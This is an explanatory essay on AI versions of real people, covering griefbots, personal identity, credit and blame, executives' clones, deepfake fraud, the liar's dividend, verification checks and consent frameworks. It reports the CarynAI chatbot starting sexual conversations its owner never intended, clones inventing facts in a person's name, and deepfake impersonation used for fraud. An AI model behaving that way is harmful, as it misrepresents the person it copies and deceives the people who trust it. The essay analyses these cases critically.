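Whether an AI version has a mind is a separate question from whether it is the same person as the original. Identical twins are different people, though both are conscious and both have moral status, meaning that others should take their interests into account for their own sake. If Anna's AI version turned out to be conscious, that would be a reason to treat it well, as a second being alongside Anna.

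Campbell and colleagues think that current griefbots are probably not conscious and arguably have no moral status. They see no clear wrong in deleting one's own griefbot, but suggest that deleting one that other people made or use may be different. To show what griefbots lack, they imagine May, whose friend Jay acts attentive, funny and loyal but feels nothing. They expect most readers to agree that May's friendship is worth less than one with an ordinary person. They also acknowledge John Danaher's opposing view that if robots consistently behave like beings with moral status, we should grant them that status too.

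The team that built the Dennett model deleted it after he died. According to Karpus and Strasser, the team had agreed with him beforehand that the model would not be kept after his death. That promise gave them a reason to delete it, whatever they thought about the model's interests.

A person might not survive as a copy even if the copy is conscious. The philosopher Wang (2026) poses a dilemma about mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. If the upload is not conscious, there is no point in its continuing, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". The same dilemma could apply to a future AI version built from someone's records, which would have a weaker claim to be that person than an upload would. It is most troubling for people who think that identity itself matters. A follower of Parfit would reply that it hardly matters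 whose consciousness it is, provided that enough of the person's memories, beliefs and plans continue.

### What ordinary people believe about copies

Arguments about personal identity rely heavily on intuitions, and the philosophers writing about AI versions mostly use their own. Campbell and colleagues report "our own intuition" that Poppy's marriage did not continue with the clone. According to Karpus and Strasser, Iglesias and colleagues argue that most people would probably rather go on living in their old bodies than as robots or bodiless digital beings. Karpus and Strasser reply that Parfit would have thought the intuitions behind this preference mistaken, but neither side gives survey results.

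Interviews with mourners offer a little evidence, since griefbot users repeatedly say that the chatbot is not really the person. But "it's not really him" could mean that the chatbot is a separate thing, that it is a poor likeness, or that nobody is there at all. To separate these meanings, researchers could describe an AI version of a woman to several groups of people and ask each group whether it is her, varying whether she is still alive, whether a second copy exists and whether her sister can tell the difference. If people said yes except when told about a second copy, they would seem to have numerical identity in mind. If their answers depended only on whether the sister could tell the difference, they would probably mean likeness.

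The product's name might also change the answers. Annoni and colleagues call for research on how labels affect users. Researchers could start by giving two groups of mourners the same griefbot, described to one group as a "digital twin" and to the other as a "role-playing system". In *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025) give a reason to expect the label to matter. They think people partly determine through grieving what they have lost. A widow who thinks of the chatbot as her husband's twin may therefore come to understand his death differently from one who thinks of it as an actor playing him.

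## What does being copied do to the person?

If an AI version of Anna is not Anna, she has to live alongside something that may speak for her while she is asleep, to people she has never met. Researchers have mostly studied the people who use AI versions, so what we know about the people being copied comes from interviews about imagined situations, a few short trials and some public cases.

### Words the original never chose

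The Conversation's *An influencer’s AI clone started offering fans mind-blowing sexual experiences* describes the case of Caryn Marjorie, a social media influencer who released a chatbot called CarynAI in May 2023. Fans paid $1 a minute to talk to it and spent $70,000 in the first week. Marjorie had expected it to treat fans much as she would, but many users became sexually aggressive, and CarynAI played along and sometimes started sexual conversations itself.

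After the arrest of the chief executive of Forever Voices, which ran CarynAI, Marjorie sold the rights to another company, BanterAI. Its version was supposed to be friendly rather than romantic, but users treated it the same way. Marjorie said users' messages disturbed her less than "what CarynAI would say back". She ended the BanterAI version in early 2024 because she felt she no longer controlled her AI persona. Meanwhile, Forever Voices had kept its own version running.

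People usually decide what to tell whom, and when to end a conversation. Marjorie could have walked away from a man who frightened her, but her chatbot, CarynAI, kept talking to him and agreed with him. It made such decisions in her name thousands of times, and she found out about them by reading the logs.

Other people are happier with their AI versions. Don Allen Stevenson III, an influencer who helped demonstrate Meta's cloning tool, wrote that he has "control over what and how it communicates", according to Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?*. He may well control its topics and tone through instructions he gives in advance, but he doesn't choose each reply, and Marjorie also thought she knew how her AI version would behave.

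An AI copy can accurately reproduce the way a person talked, but for the wrong audience. Voinea and colleagues imagine a single model of a grandmother, built from all her relationships, that answers her grandchildren the way she used to talk to her lovers. She did once talk that way, but only to people she chose.

An AI version can also keep presenting opinions as the person's own after she has given them up. Even if the builder adds Anna's new messages to its records every day, the AI version will miss any change of mind she never wrote about.

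### Fears of being replaced

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at the University of British Columbia presented 20 people of various ages and backgrounds with eight speculative scenarios about AI versions. In The Conversation's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*, the researchers group the participants' worries under three headings:

- "Doppelgänger-phobia" is fear of the AI version itself and of its misuse. Participants worried that it could exploit their identity or take their place.
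- "Identity fragmentation" is a disturbance in how people see themselves. Participants feared losing some of what made them unique.
- "Living memories" concerns people who use an AI version of someone they already know. Participants worried that it would misrepresent that person, or that the user would become too attached to it.

These fears call for different remedies. Strict rules against fraud could reassure someone who fears exploitation, but would do nothing for someone who feels less of an individual because a copy exists, even if no one misuses it. The study can't show how common either fear is, because its 20 participants were reacting to situations the researchers had invented, and none had to live with a copy.

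### Meeting one's own AI version

Some of the same researchers later built the copies. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) first showed 14 social media users eight ideas for AI versions, such as one that turns down invitations and another that comments on friends' posts. Six of the 14 then supplied 100 of their messages each, which the researchers used to make GPT-4 imitate each person. Three friends of each person chatted with the imitation for five minutes, knowing that it was an AI, and the six participants read the transcripts.

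The people copied in the study expected to become more like their AI versions. Some thought they might pick up habits that their friends had liked in the AI version, and one participant called this personal growth, as long as he chose traits he already wanted to work on. Others felt they would have to keep up the impression the AI version had made. Someone whose AI version is warmer than they are must either act more cheerful than they feel or seem cold by comparison. One friend in the study found an AI version so much more enthusiastic than the real person that it felt like being "catfished", or tricked by a false online profile.

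Another friend asked an AI version to name the worst film it had ever watched. It named *The Room*, a popular answer online, but the friend knew the real person had never seen it. A new acquaintance would probably have believed the answer.

Liu and colleagues recorded what people thought they would do, but did not observe whether their behaviour changed. All 32 participants were under 35. In *Creating text-based AI clones of myself*, 12 people built AI versions of themselves and used them for seven days. At first they gave the AI versions particular jobs, but later they used them to explore who they were and for something closer to a relationship. Unexpected replies led participants to question their own identity.

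When an AI version says something about a person that surprises her, the reply could be useful or upsetting, depending on where it came from. If Anna's AI version says she resents her sister, the reply may reflect a pattern in ten years of messages that she had missed, or it may be what people in her situation commonly say. Anna can't tell which from the reply alone, and she may give it too much weight because it sounds like her.

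Some designers hope to use this likeness in mental health support. In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, participants were more emotionally and intellectually engaged with a chatbot modelled on themselves than with a generic counsellor. But the paper also warns that a copy could repeat someone's harsh self-criticism back to them and make it worse, and that adolescents may struggle to separate their identity from the copy's influence. The 16 professionals and six users interviewed for *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) raised similar concerns about confused identity and about who is really making the decisions.

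### Does a copy make a person less scarce?

There is only one of each person, and nobody can be in two places at once. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), Danaher and Nyholm ask whether copying someone changes this and whether it makes the person less valuable. They describe people as instrumentally scarce because each person can serve only a few purposes at a time, and intrinsically scarce because each person's identity and experiences are theirs alone, however useful they are to others.

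An AI version can reduce instrumental scarcity by doing some of the person's work elsewhere. Danaher and Nyholm think that this could make people more useful, but that the overall effect on value varies a great deal because too much of anything can flood a market. Intrinsic scarcity does not change, and copies may even make people more aware of it.

Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, add a third kind, relational scarcity. People can keep up only so many relationships and have limited time and attention for each. An AI version lets people have more conversations with something like Anna. But on this account, a relationship is valuable for its own sake only if both people experience it. The AI version almost certainly experiences nothing, and Anna may not know that the conversation took place.

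Suppose Anna mentors ten students, and her university offers her AI version to 300 more. Ben, one of the 300, asks it why his statistical model won't run, and it tells him. Danaher and Nyholm's claim seems right here, because Anna has helped someone she had no time to meet. But this is true only if the answer draws on something of hers. If any competent chatbot would have given the same answer, the university has only put her name on it.

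The next week Ben asks the AI version whether he should give up his degree. It may give excellent advice, but he would also want to know that Anna had read his work, noticed that he'd stopped speaking in seminars, and thought him worth an hour she could have spent on someone else. An hour with the AI version takes none of her time, so it doesn't show him that. When he later needs a reference, she can't write one because she doesn't know him.

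This supports Voinea and colleagues, as do interviews by Liu and colleagues. Several of the friends they interviewed said they would be displeased if someone used an AI version to keep in touch with them, and one said it could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship. Their friend would be making less effort, even though they would be getting more messages.

Copies might still improve close relationships indirectly. Voinea and colleagues suggest that an AI version could free the original's time for the people who matter most to her. They also describe one that keeps a lonely grandparent company between video calls and sends the grandchild a summary. Anna's AI version could likewise alert her that Ben had asked three times about leaving, so that she could phone him herself. If it also saves her four hours a week, she can spend them on her ten students, unless the university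 responds by assigning her 20 more.

*There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) argues that nothing supports the claim that copies make people less valuable. Sweeney, in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, agrees that copies can't change how scarce a person is in the relevant sense, but thinks they can still undermine the value of being unique.

If "valuable" means how much a person matters morally, the sceptics seem to be right, since nobody thinks a triplet matters less than an only child. But Anna could become less valuable to her employer, even if her AI version is much worse than she is. A university that can keep the AI version running has less reason to renew her contract or raise her pay.

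### Credit and blame

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested how much people credit or blame a person for text written by an AI version of them. They asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, a fictional blogger who publishes a post after only skimming it. Robin had written the post unaided, used a standard language model, or used a model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either helpful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

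The table shows how many points Robin gained or lost by using a model, compared with writing the post unaided.

| | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, personalised model | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| Blame, personalised model | +13.2 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

In all three countries, Robin got less credit for writing with a standard model than for writing unaided. With the personalised model, the loss was too small to be statistically significant. Some participants explained that the personalised model was drawing on Robin's own work. In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with unaided writing, but Robin got 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. The difference in credit between the two models was significant in every country except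 China.

Using AI did not significantly reduce blame anywhere, and British participants blamed Robin more for using either model. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), participants did not consider themselves the authors of AI-generated text, but often put their names to it without crediting the AI. This effect did not require a personalised model, and participants felt more ownership of the text when they had more control over it. So observers may credit Anna with a text because a model learned from her, even though she doesn't feel that she wrote it.

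Robin could have read the post properly before publishing it, but someone whose AI version talks to strangers by itself can't check what it says first. People might blame that person less because they never saw the words, or more because they let a machine speak for them unsupervised. No published experiment seems to have compared the two situations.

### A promise and a false accusation

Suppose Anna's AI version promises Ben a reference by Friday. People normally bind themselves by choosing to promise, and Anna didn't choose to make this promise. But if she had told her students to treat what the AI version said as coming from her, Ben had good reason to rely on it. She should then write the reference or warn him in time, as she would if a human assistant had promised too much on her behalf. If a student had built the AI version from her recorded lectures without telling her, she would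 have no obligation to Ben, but the student would owe both of them an explanation.

Suppose an AI version of Anna falsely tells Ben that one of her colleagues faked data. The accusation harms both the colleague and Anna, who appears to have made it. If Anna runs the AI version herself, the colleague can reasonably expect her to correct the accusation and stop it from being repeated. Anna may have a complaint against the company that made the system if it assured her that the system wouldn't discuss her colleagues. Ben deserves much of the blame if he spent an hour coaxing out the accusation and then posted it as Anna's opinion. An operator that learns of the accusation and leaves the system running is more to blame than one that didn't know.

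When an AI version of a person says something harmful, everyone involved might truthfully say they didn't choose the words, and the AI version can't apologise or pay damages. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. But people are often to blame for harm they didn't intend, as when a dog owner leaves the gate open and the dog bites someone. Language models are known to invent facts, so anyone who lets one speak to the public as a real person is taking a foreseeable risk. The gap therefore remains only for harms that nobody could reasonably have expected.

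The people copied in Liu and colleagues' study all said they would take responsibility if their AI version behaved badly, and would contact the affected friend to put things right. They typically divided the blame between themselves and the developers, and one said that having agreed to the AI version made it "kind of on me".

By this reasoning, Marjorie has some responsibility for releasing CarynAI, since she agreed to it and sold access to it. She had much less control over its replies than Forever Voices did. She seems to have no responsibility for the version that Forever Voices kept running after she moved to another company.

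### Two histories under one name

An AI version that talks to people builds up a history with them that the real person doesn't share. Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, illustrates the problem with two episodes of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The engineer Geordi La Forge has the ship's computer simulate a scientist, Leah Brahms, from her technical records and other information to help him with a repair, and he falls for the simulation. When the real Brahms comes aboard, he expects her to behave like the simulation, but she doesn't, and she is angry when she discovers the program.

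Young says La Forge had "relational access" to Brahms. Surveillance lets someone observe her and profiling lets them infer things about her, but a simulation lets them practise a relationship with her as often as they like. Brahms took no part in La Forge's conversations with the simulation, yet they shaped how he treated her when they met. This fictional story can't show how often this would happen, but a student who has spent a term confiding in Anna's AI version could walk into her office with similar expectations.

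Anna could prepare by reading the transcripts, but with 300 students, that would use up the time the AI version had saved. Some students may also have told it things they would never tell her. A summary would be quicker but might leave out the remark that Ben remembers best. She could also announce that nothing the AI version said counts as coming from her. That would be fair if the students had known it from the start, but Ben may already have changed his plans because of what it said.

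Making the AI version more faithful wouldn't solve this. Brunet argues that the best possible copy would change as the original would have changed, with the "same climate, different weather", rather than stay identical to her. Suppose the AI version consoles 50 students who have failed an exam, and comes to think that the exam is unfair. Anna might have reached the same conclusion if she had met those students, but she didn't, and she still defends the exam. The university could reset the AI version every month to match her latest records, but that would erase its memory of what it had told Ben, who would still remember the conversation.

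Anna may also never hear about most of the differences. The friends whom Liu and colleagues interviewed said they would tend not to mention small mistakes in an AI version of someone, because it would be awkward. They were more willing to speak up if the mistake was serious and the person was a close friend. Acquaintances are less likely to notice a mistake, and less likely to tell her if they do.

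## What happens to trust when a message may come from an AI version?

Someone who openly uses an AI version of themselves may seem not to care about the people who talk to it, while someone who uses one secretly may seem dishonest. People who have heard enough about cloned voices may also start to doubt messages from friends who have never used AI.

### Executives who send an AI version

Jeremy Allaire built his AI version with Anthropic's Claude, using his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. The Straits Times reports that he opened it to the more than 1,000 employees at Circle so they could test ideas on it before bringing them to him. He described it as available to anyone "who wants to have a dialogue with me", although he does not take part in these conversations himself.

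*Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (Irish Times, 2026) describes an animated Zuckerberg that could talk to employees and give them feedback. Meta was training it on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on strategy. The company hoped it would make employees feel more connected to him. The project was at an early stage in April 2026.

Zuckerberg also has a "CEO agent", which finds information for him and doesn't imitate anyone. Uzzi and Ottino (2026) warn in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* that such an agent may cut a leader off from people who would have challenged him. An AI version that employees consult first could have a similar effect. If a Circle engineer hears Allaire's usual objections from the bot, she may drop her idea without giving Allaire the argument that might have changed his mind.

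The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026) describes a call on 24 April in which an AI version of Sam Sidhu, chief executive of the American regional bank Customers Bank, spoke to investors for nearly half an hour. Only then did Sidhu tell listeners about the clone and take questions himself. One analyst said she was "still recovering from the shock". Now that listeners knew about the clone, the chief financial officer evidently felt that he had to vouch for himself, and he assured them that his own presentation "was me the whole time".

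The clone delivered prepared remarks, so investors probably heard what the bank wanted to tell them and were mistaken only about who was speaking. But analysts may listen for how a chief executive sounds when he discusses a bad loan, and they can't learn that from a clone's voice. The bank's shares fell 4% that day and recovered the next trading day. The results included a loss on a property loan, so we can't tell whether investors minded the clone. Burleigh (2026), in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead*, reports that Klarna and Zoom have also presented results with AI versions of their chief executives.

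People may not accept an AI version even when they are told it is one. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings. "They actually want to meet me," he told The Straits Times. The school also lets students practise business pitches on AI versions of its professors. That seems a better use, because a student rehearsing a pitch wants repetition more than a professor's attention.

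Employees also need to know how much authority an AI version has. An article from the human-resources association SHRM raises the question of whom they should follow if the chief executive's clone and their own manager disagree. The chief executive has to tell staff whether the clone's answers are decisions, advice or only guesses at what he might say, because they can't work this out from how faithful the clone is.

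### Why leaders hesitate to delegate conversations

Leaders seem to expect that sending an AI in their place will look uncaring. *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered studies, with 2,507 participants, on AI assistants that talk to staff on a manager's behalf.

In the first study, 206 American managers said they would let an assistant collect feedback from their staff, instead of asking for it themselves, 44% of the time on average. When asked when and why they wouldn't use it, 53% mentioned showing care and 28% keeping control.

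The second study tested both reasons. The researchers asked 1,199 adults to imagine managing a team of 20, then showed them ChatGPT's reply to an employee who felt overwhelmed. Those who saw a warm reply would use the assistant 32% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw a distant one. Telling participants that managers could fully control the assistant made a smaller difference (29% versus 24%).

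The third study compared an AI assistant with a human one. The 302 managers would use the AI 41% of the time and the human 49%. They expected the AI to convey less care, which statistically explained part of the gap, but they expected about the same control over either assistant. Raveendhran and colleagues conclude that the reluctance is specific to AI. That is true of the seven- or eight-point gap, but managers with a human assistant still wanted to do about half the communicating themselves.

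In the last study, 599 managers believed they were leading a real online team. For each of six topics, they chose whether to ask team members for feedback themselves or send an AI assistant to do it. They sent the assistant 71% of the time on operational topics, such as deadlines, but only 31% of the time on sensitive ones, such as bullying.

None of these assistants imitated the manager. Employees might find an assistant with the manager's face and voice warmer, or they might see it as a more elaborate way for the manager to avoid showing up in person. The studies also measured what leaders would choose, and employees may not react as their leaders expect.

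### Emails that AI helped to write

Most of the evidence on employees' reactions comes from studies of assistance, in which AI helps write a message that the manager then sends. The manager has at least had the chance to read and change an AI-written email, so results about emails may not apply to delegation, in which an AI clone holds the conversation and answers questions by itself.

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 American professionals about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, explains that each participant saw one of eight scenarios. These varied how much of the email AI had written and whether the sender was the participant or their supervisor. The table combines Dolan's figures on authorship with those on sincerity and professionalism from University of Florida's *Is writing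 with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

| Participants who agreed that | Light AI help | Heavy AI help |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% (AI prompt not shown) |
| The supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| The supervisor's email was professional | 95% | 69–73% |

Participants did not find the heavily assisted emails less effective, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for this purpose. They mainly thought less of the supervisor. They were more lenient about their own use of AI. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon suggests this is because people assume they have read through their own emails carefully, but imagine that a manager who used AI didn't want to take the time.

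The University of Florida also says that employees can often detect AI-written text. This survey can't support that claim, because the researchers pointed out which parts AI had written or edited. Cardon himself says that participants in earlier research struggled to detect it.

Another study by Cardon and Coman separates the effect of a message's wording from the effect of knowing who or what wrote it. As the University of Florida describes it, ChatGPT and a Google tool each wrote a correction, a congratulation and an apology for professionals to read. The readers viewed every message positively when they didn't know where it came from. When they learned that AI had written the messages, four of the six seemed less sincere and caring. The Wade Test found a similar effect on how helpful people thought a chief executive's answers were.

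These results suggest that warm wording won't help leaders as much as they expect. In Raveendhran's second study, people were more willing to use an assistant that wrote kindly. But employees seem to judge kindness partly by the effort behind it, and an AI puts no more effort into a warm email than a cold one.

### Suspecting someone of secret use

These findings give managers a reason to hide their use of AI, since readers liked the same messages better when they didn't know AI was involved. Zhu and Molnar's participants also assumed that people had written their own emails unless told otherwise, so hidden use will often go unnoticed.

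Secretly using an AI version damages trust if the recipient finds out. Suppose Anna lets her AI version answer some of Ben's emails for a year without telling him, and he discovers it. He can't tell whether she or the software wrote the email that persuaded him to stay at university, so he has reason to doubt all her emails. If she had labelled the AI version's replies, he could have gone on trusting the rest.

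Suspicion also harms people who write every word themselves. Cardon expects scepticism to grow as AI writing becomes indistinguishable from human writing, and thinks that merely suspecting a manager of using AI is already a problem. If employees think there is an even chance that AI wrote most of their boss's note, averaging the figures for light and heavy use in Cardon and Coman's survey suggests that 62% to 68% would find the boss sincere, instead of 83%, even if the boss wrote the whole note. This estimate is rough because the survey didn't test readers who were unsure, and the real drop could be larger or smaller.

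Cardon thinks people will want more spoken conversations and in-person meetings as a result. Meetings take up the time AI was supposed to save, but that is partly why they are good evidence that someone cares.

### Impostors

If Anna secretly used AI to write her emails to Ben, she would mislead him about who wrote them, but they would still come from her account with her approval. An impostor sends messages without the knowledge of the person they impersonate.

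Fraudsters rely on people normally believing that others are who they say they are. The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls the broader habit of believing what others say a "truth default", which people abandon only when something makes them suspicious. The habit is sensible, because most messages are honest and nobody has time to check them all. But it also lets someone who successfully imitates a colleague or a daughter benefit from trust that the real person spent years earning.

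In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected fraud at first but set those doubts aside after a video call, because the people on it looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. All of them were deepfakes. The employee transferred HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

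The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all internet crime complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The average loss in these cases was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, but this doesn't show that AI makes fraud more profitable. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams, which cost victims far more than most other frauds, with or without AI.

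The total also doesn't show how often criminals imitated a particular person. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists fake social profiles and identity documents among the uses of AI, alongside voice clones and videos of public figures or loved ones. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, older adults lost $352 million, or 39% of the AI total. People aged 60 and over suffered 37% of all reported losses, so AI fraud doesn't seem to target older people much more than other fraud does.

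Most impersonation apparently still doesn't use AI. In business email compromise, criminals use email to trick companies into sending them money, often by posing as an executive or a supplier. Companies lost about $3 billion to it in 2025, and the FBI attributed only a little over $30 million of that to AI-generated emails and cloned voices. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Investment fraud shows a similar gap between total losses and those attributed to AI. Many of those frauds may not have used AI, though iTnews takes the gap to mean that most victims didn't recognise it.

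### How much is a suspicion worth?

If people tried to protect themselves by doubting every message that seemed slightly wrong, only about 2% of their suspicions would be correct, assuming that they judged as IMPersona's judges did and that one message in 100 came from an AI version. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 messages, using the rates at which the judges flagged the best AI version (55.6%) and people they knew (29.5%).

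| Who sent it | Flagged as AI | Accepted as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI version | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Real person | 2,920 | 6,980 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,976 | 7,024 | 10,000 |

Accepting a message is weak reassurance too, because it lowers the chance that AI sent it only from 1% to 0.6%.

Bayes' rule gives the same 2% from the odds that a message comes from AI:

odds after a flag = odds before × (0.556 / 0.295) = (1/99) × 1.88 ≈ 1/53

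A flag nearly doubles the odds that a message came from AI, so odds that start very low stay low. A flagged message would be more likely than not to come from AI only if AI versions sent more than about 35% of all messages. Ben could also wait for more flags on the same sender's messages, but starting from a chance of one in 100, he would need eight independent flags to pass even odds. In practice the flags wouldn't be independent, because a friend who naturally writes stiff, complete sentences would keep making him suspicious.

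These rates come from judges who knew they might be talking to a machine. Other systems and kinds of message would give different rates. The share of impostors also depends on what the message asks for. An urgent request for money is much more likely to come from a fraudster than a question about lunch is. So Ben can go on trusting messages about lunch and check every request for money, even if it sounds exactly like his sister.

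### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Once people know that anyone's voice can be cloned, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". The lie doesn't require AI. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Good voice clones make such claims more plausible.

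In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real scandals involving politicians or, in two of the experiments, watched video of them. Some then read a response, invented by the researchers, in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

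When participants had read about the scandal, both versions raised support for the politician among backers of different parties. They worked better than apologising or saying nothing, and at least as well as a simple denial. When participants had watched video of the scandal, the false claims mostly failed, although blaming opponents worked in one experiment.

The claims did not consistently make participants doubt that the scandal had happened, and they generally did not reduce trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues had expected the claims to work mainly by creating doubt. Some people may instead have welcomed an excuse to keep supporting the politician. If so, better ways of proving that a recording is real would only partly solve the problem, though a fact-check removed the politician's benefit from the claims in one experiment.

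The results for video may also be out of date. The researchers finished these experiments by the end of 2023, when convincing fake videos were rarer. Choong found that listeners have since become more suspicious of genuine voice recordings. Viewers today might be more willing to believe a politician who calls a real video fake, but someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

Private individuals can use the same excuse. A man who leaves his former wife an abusive voicemail can tell their friends that someone cloned his voice. No journalist will investigate, and the friends can't settle the question by listening more carefully.

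### Checks that don't depend on recognising someone

The FBI advises people to "Take a Beat" by resisting pressure and assessing the situation before handing over money or information. A pause gives them time to check, but the Arup employee was already suspicious and still needed a better test than looking at the faces on the call.

Families can agree on a password and ask for it when a relative calls in trouble. An impostor with a perfect voice clone would still need to know the word. Suppose an impostor guesses it once in 1,000 attempts, a real relative forgets it one time in ten, and one caller in 100 is an impostor. After a correct answer, the chance that the caller is an impostor falls from 1% to about one in 90,000. After a wrong answer, it rises only to about 9%, because forgetful relatives far outnumber impostors. A wrong answer is therefore a reason to check further rather than hang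 up, since the caller may really be a relative in trouble.

Passwords work only between people who have arranged one, so they can't protect a politician's voters or a company's customers. Frightened people may also forget to ask for the password. If a family agrees on its password by text message, the password will be in the records that someone might use to build an AI version, so agreeing on it in person is safer.

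Calling back is simpler. The recipient hangs up and calls a number they already had, or asks a colleague who can reach the supposed sender separately. This works equally well against the many impostors who don't use AI. It fails if criminals control the real person's phone number, as in the 971 complaints about SIM swapping made to the FBI in 2025. It also fails when the real person can't answer, which is when an urgent request is hardest to refuse. A company can reduce that risk by requiring a second person to approve any large payment.

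Signed provenance records help with pictures and recordings. A camera or editing program attaches a record of where a file came from and how it has changed, and signs that record with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. If a politician called a journalist's video fake, a signed record would give the journalist good evidence against the claim.

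But most genuine recordings have no such record, and websites may remove it when people share a file. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of a fake. If the public treated it as strong evidence, liars could even more easily dismiss an unsigned video that a bystander took on an old phone. A valid signature doesn't prove that the content is true either, since a camera can sign a genuine recording of a staged scene. These records also don't help someone on an ordinary phone call.

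These checks can show that a message came from Anna's account or had her approval, but not that she wrote it. If she has set up an AI version to answer Ben, it can reply from her phone, she can sign its messages with her key, and she could tell it the password. When Ben calls back to ask whether the message was hers, she can say yes, and he has only her word for whether she wrote it or let the AI version write it.

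## What counts as consent to being copied, and what does the law require?

Anna can decide whether an AI version of her answers Ben from her phone. Other people learn that a company has copied them only when a journalist writes about it. The obvious difference is consent, but agreeing to be copied doesn't settle questions such as what the AI version may say and whether the person can ever stop it. The law settles some of these questions, mostly for faces and voices.

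### Five conditions, applied to a mother's chatbot

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, the philosophers who defined digital duplicates, also proposed a test for when it is permissible to create and use one. They wanted conditions that most people could accept whatever moral theory they hold, and Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* likens the result to a baseline checklist:

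- The person copied gives informed consent to the creation and continuing use of the AI version.
- The AI version has at least some positive value.
- The people who deal with it know what it is.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce its risks.
- The situation doesn't call for the person's real presence.

Sarah Baldeo's chatbot for her son easily meets several of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions. She made it herself, so she knew who was copying her and why, and she could try it before he did. Danaher and Nyholm ask for all of this, as well as a right to withdraw at any time. They also require the AI version to have some value. They would accept one that merely amuses its owner, but not one that is valuable only to a fraudster. Baldeo's chatbot meets this condition because it gave her son advice while she was travelling. He also knew he was using a chatbot.

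Reducing the risks is the condition Danaher and Nyholm expect to cause the most trouble, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. Baldeo uploaded her family's rules and private texts, and she can't keep track of them as she could a notebook in a drawer. By default, Danaher and Nyholm put the burden on whoever has the most control over the AI version's effects, which here is partly Baldeo and partly the company that runs the system.

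Whether the chatbot meets the condition about real presence depends on the conversation. A chatbot can supply the good argument a boy needs when he wants to visit a coffee shop, but he needs his mother herself when he wants to tell her that a classmate is bullying him. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone who is too busy to talk to their spouse in the evening and has a duplicate do it. They accept that expectations vary, since paying people to mourn at a funeral seems disrespectful in some cultures and respectful in others. Tech Policy Press confusingly lists this condition as "contextual integrity", a phrase that usually names an idea about privacy.

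Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five conditions is enough to make an AI version permissible, so one that fails the test isn't necessarily wrong. A permissible version may still be a bad idea. Their consent condition also covers only the person copied, yet some of the words Baldeo uploaded were her 15-year-old son's, because her screenshots showed conversations.

### A framework that starts from harm

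Nyholm also helped to write *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a framework that gives consent a less fixed role. The framework came out of an experts' meeting in Singapore in September 2025, and the journal version appeared in July 2026. It bases judgements on harm and proportionality, supported by four values: permission to use the person's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each value can differ between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment.

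The two approaches would often lead to the same conclusion. Both depend on the particular use of an AI version, and Danaher and Nyholm also want its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. The conclusions are most likely to differ when consent is missing and the harm looks small.

Suppose a school wants pupils to question an AI version of a politician who died 20 years ago and left no instructions. Danaher and Nyholm would normally rule out copying people without their consent for some decades after they die, perhaps the roughly 70 years that copyright lasts, but they allow that research on a public figure might justify an exception. Under Hurshman and colleagues' framework, the school might not need an exception, because it could argue that a labelled AI version does little harm, teaches pupils something, and uses only the politician's public speeches.

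Weighing harms is unreliable in practice because the people who want the AI version usually do the weighing. A company can easily persuade itself that putting a writer's name on some editing tips hurts nobody. When the person is alive and can be asked, requiring consent seems safer. Weighing harms makes more sense for people who can't be asked.

### What a yes has to cover

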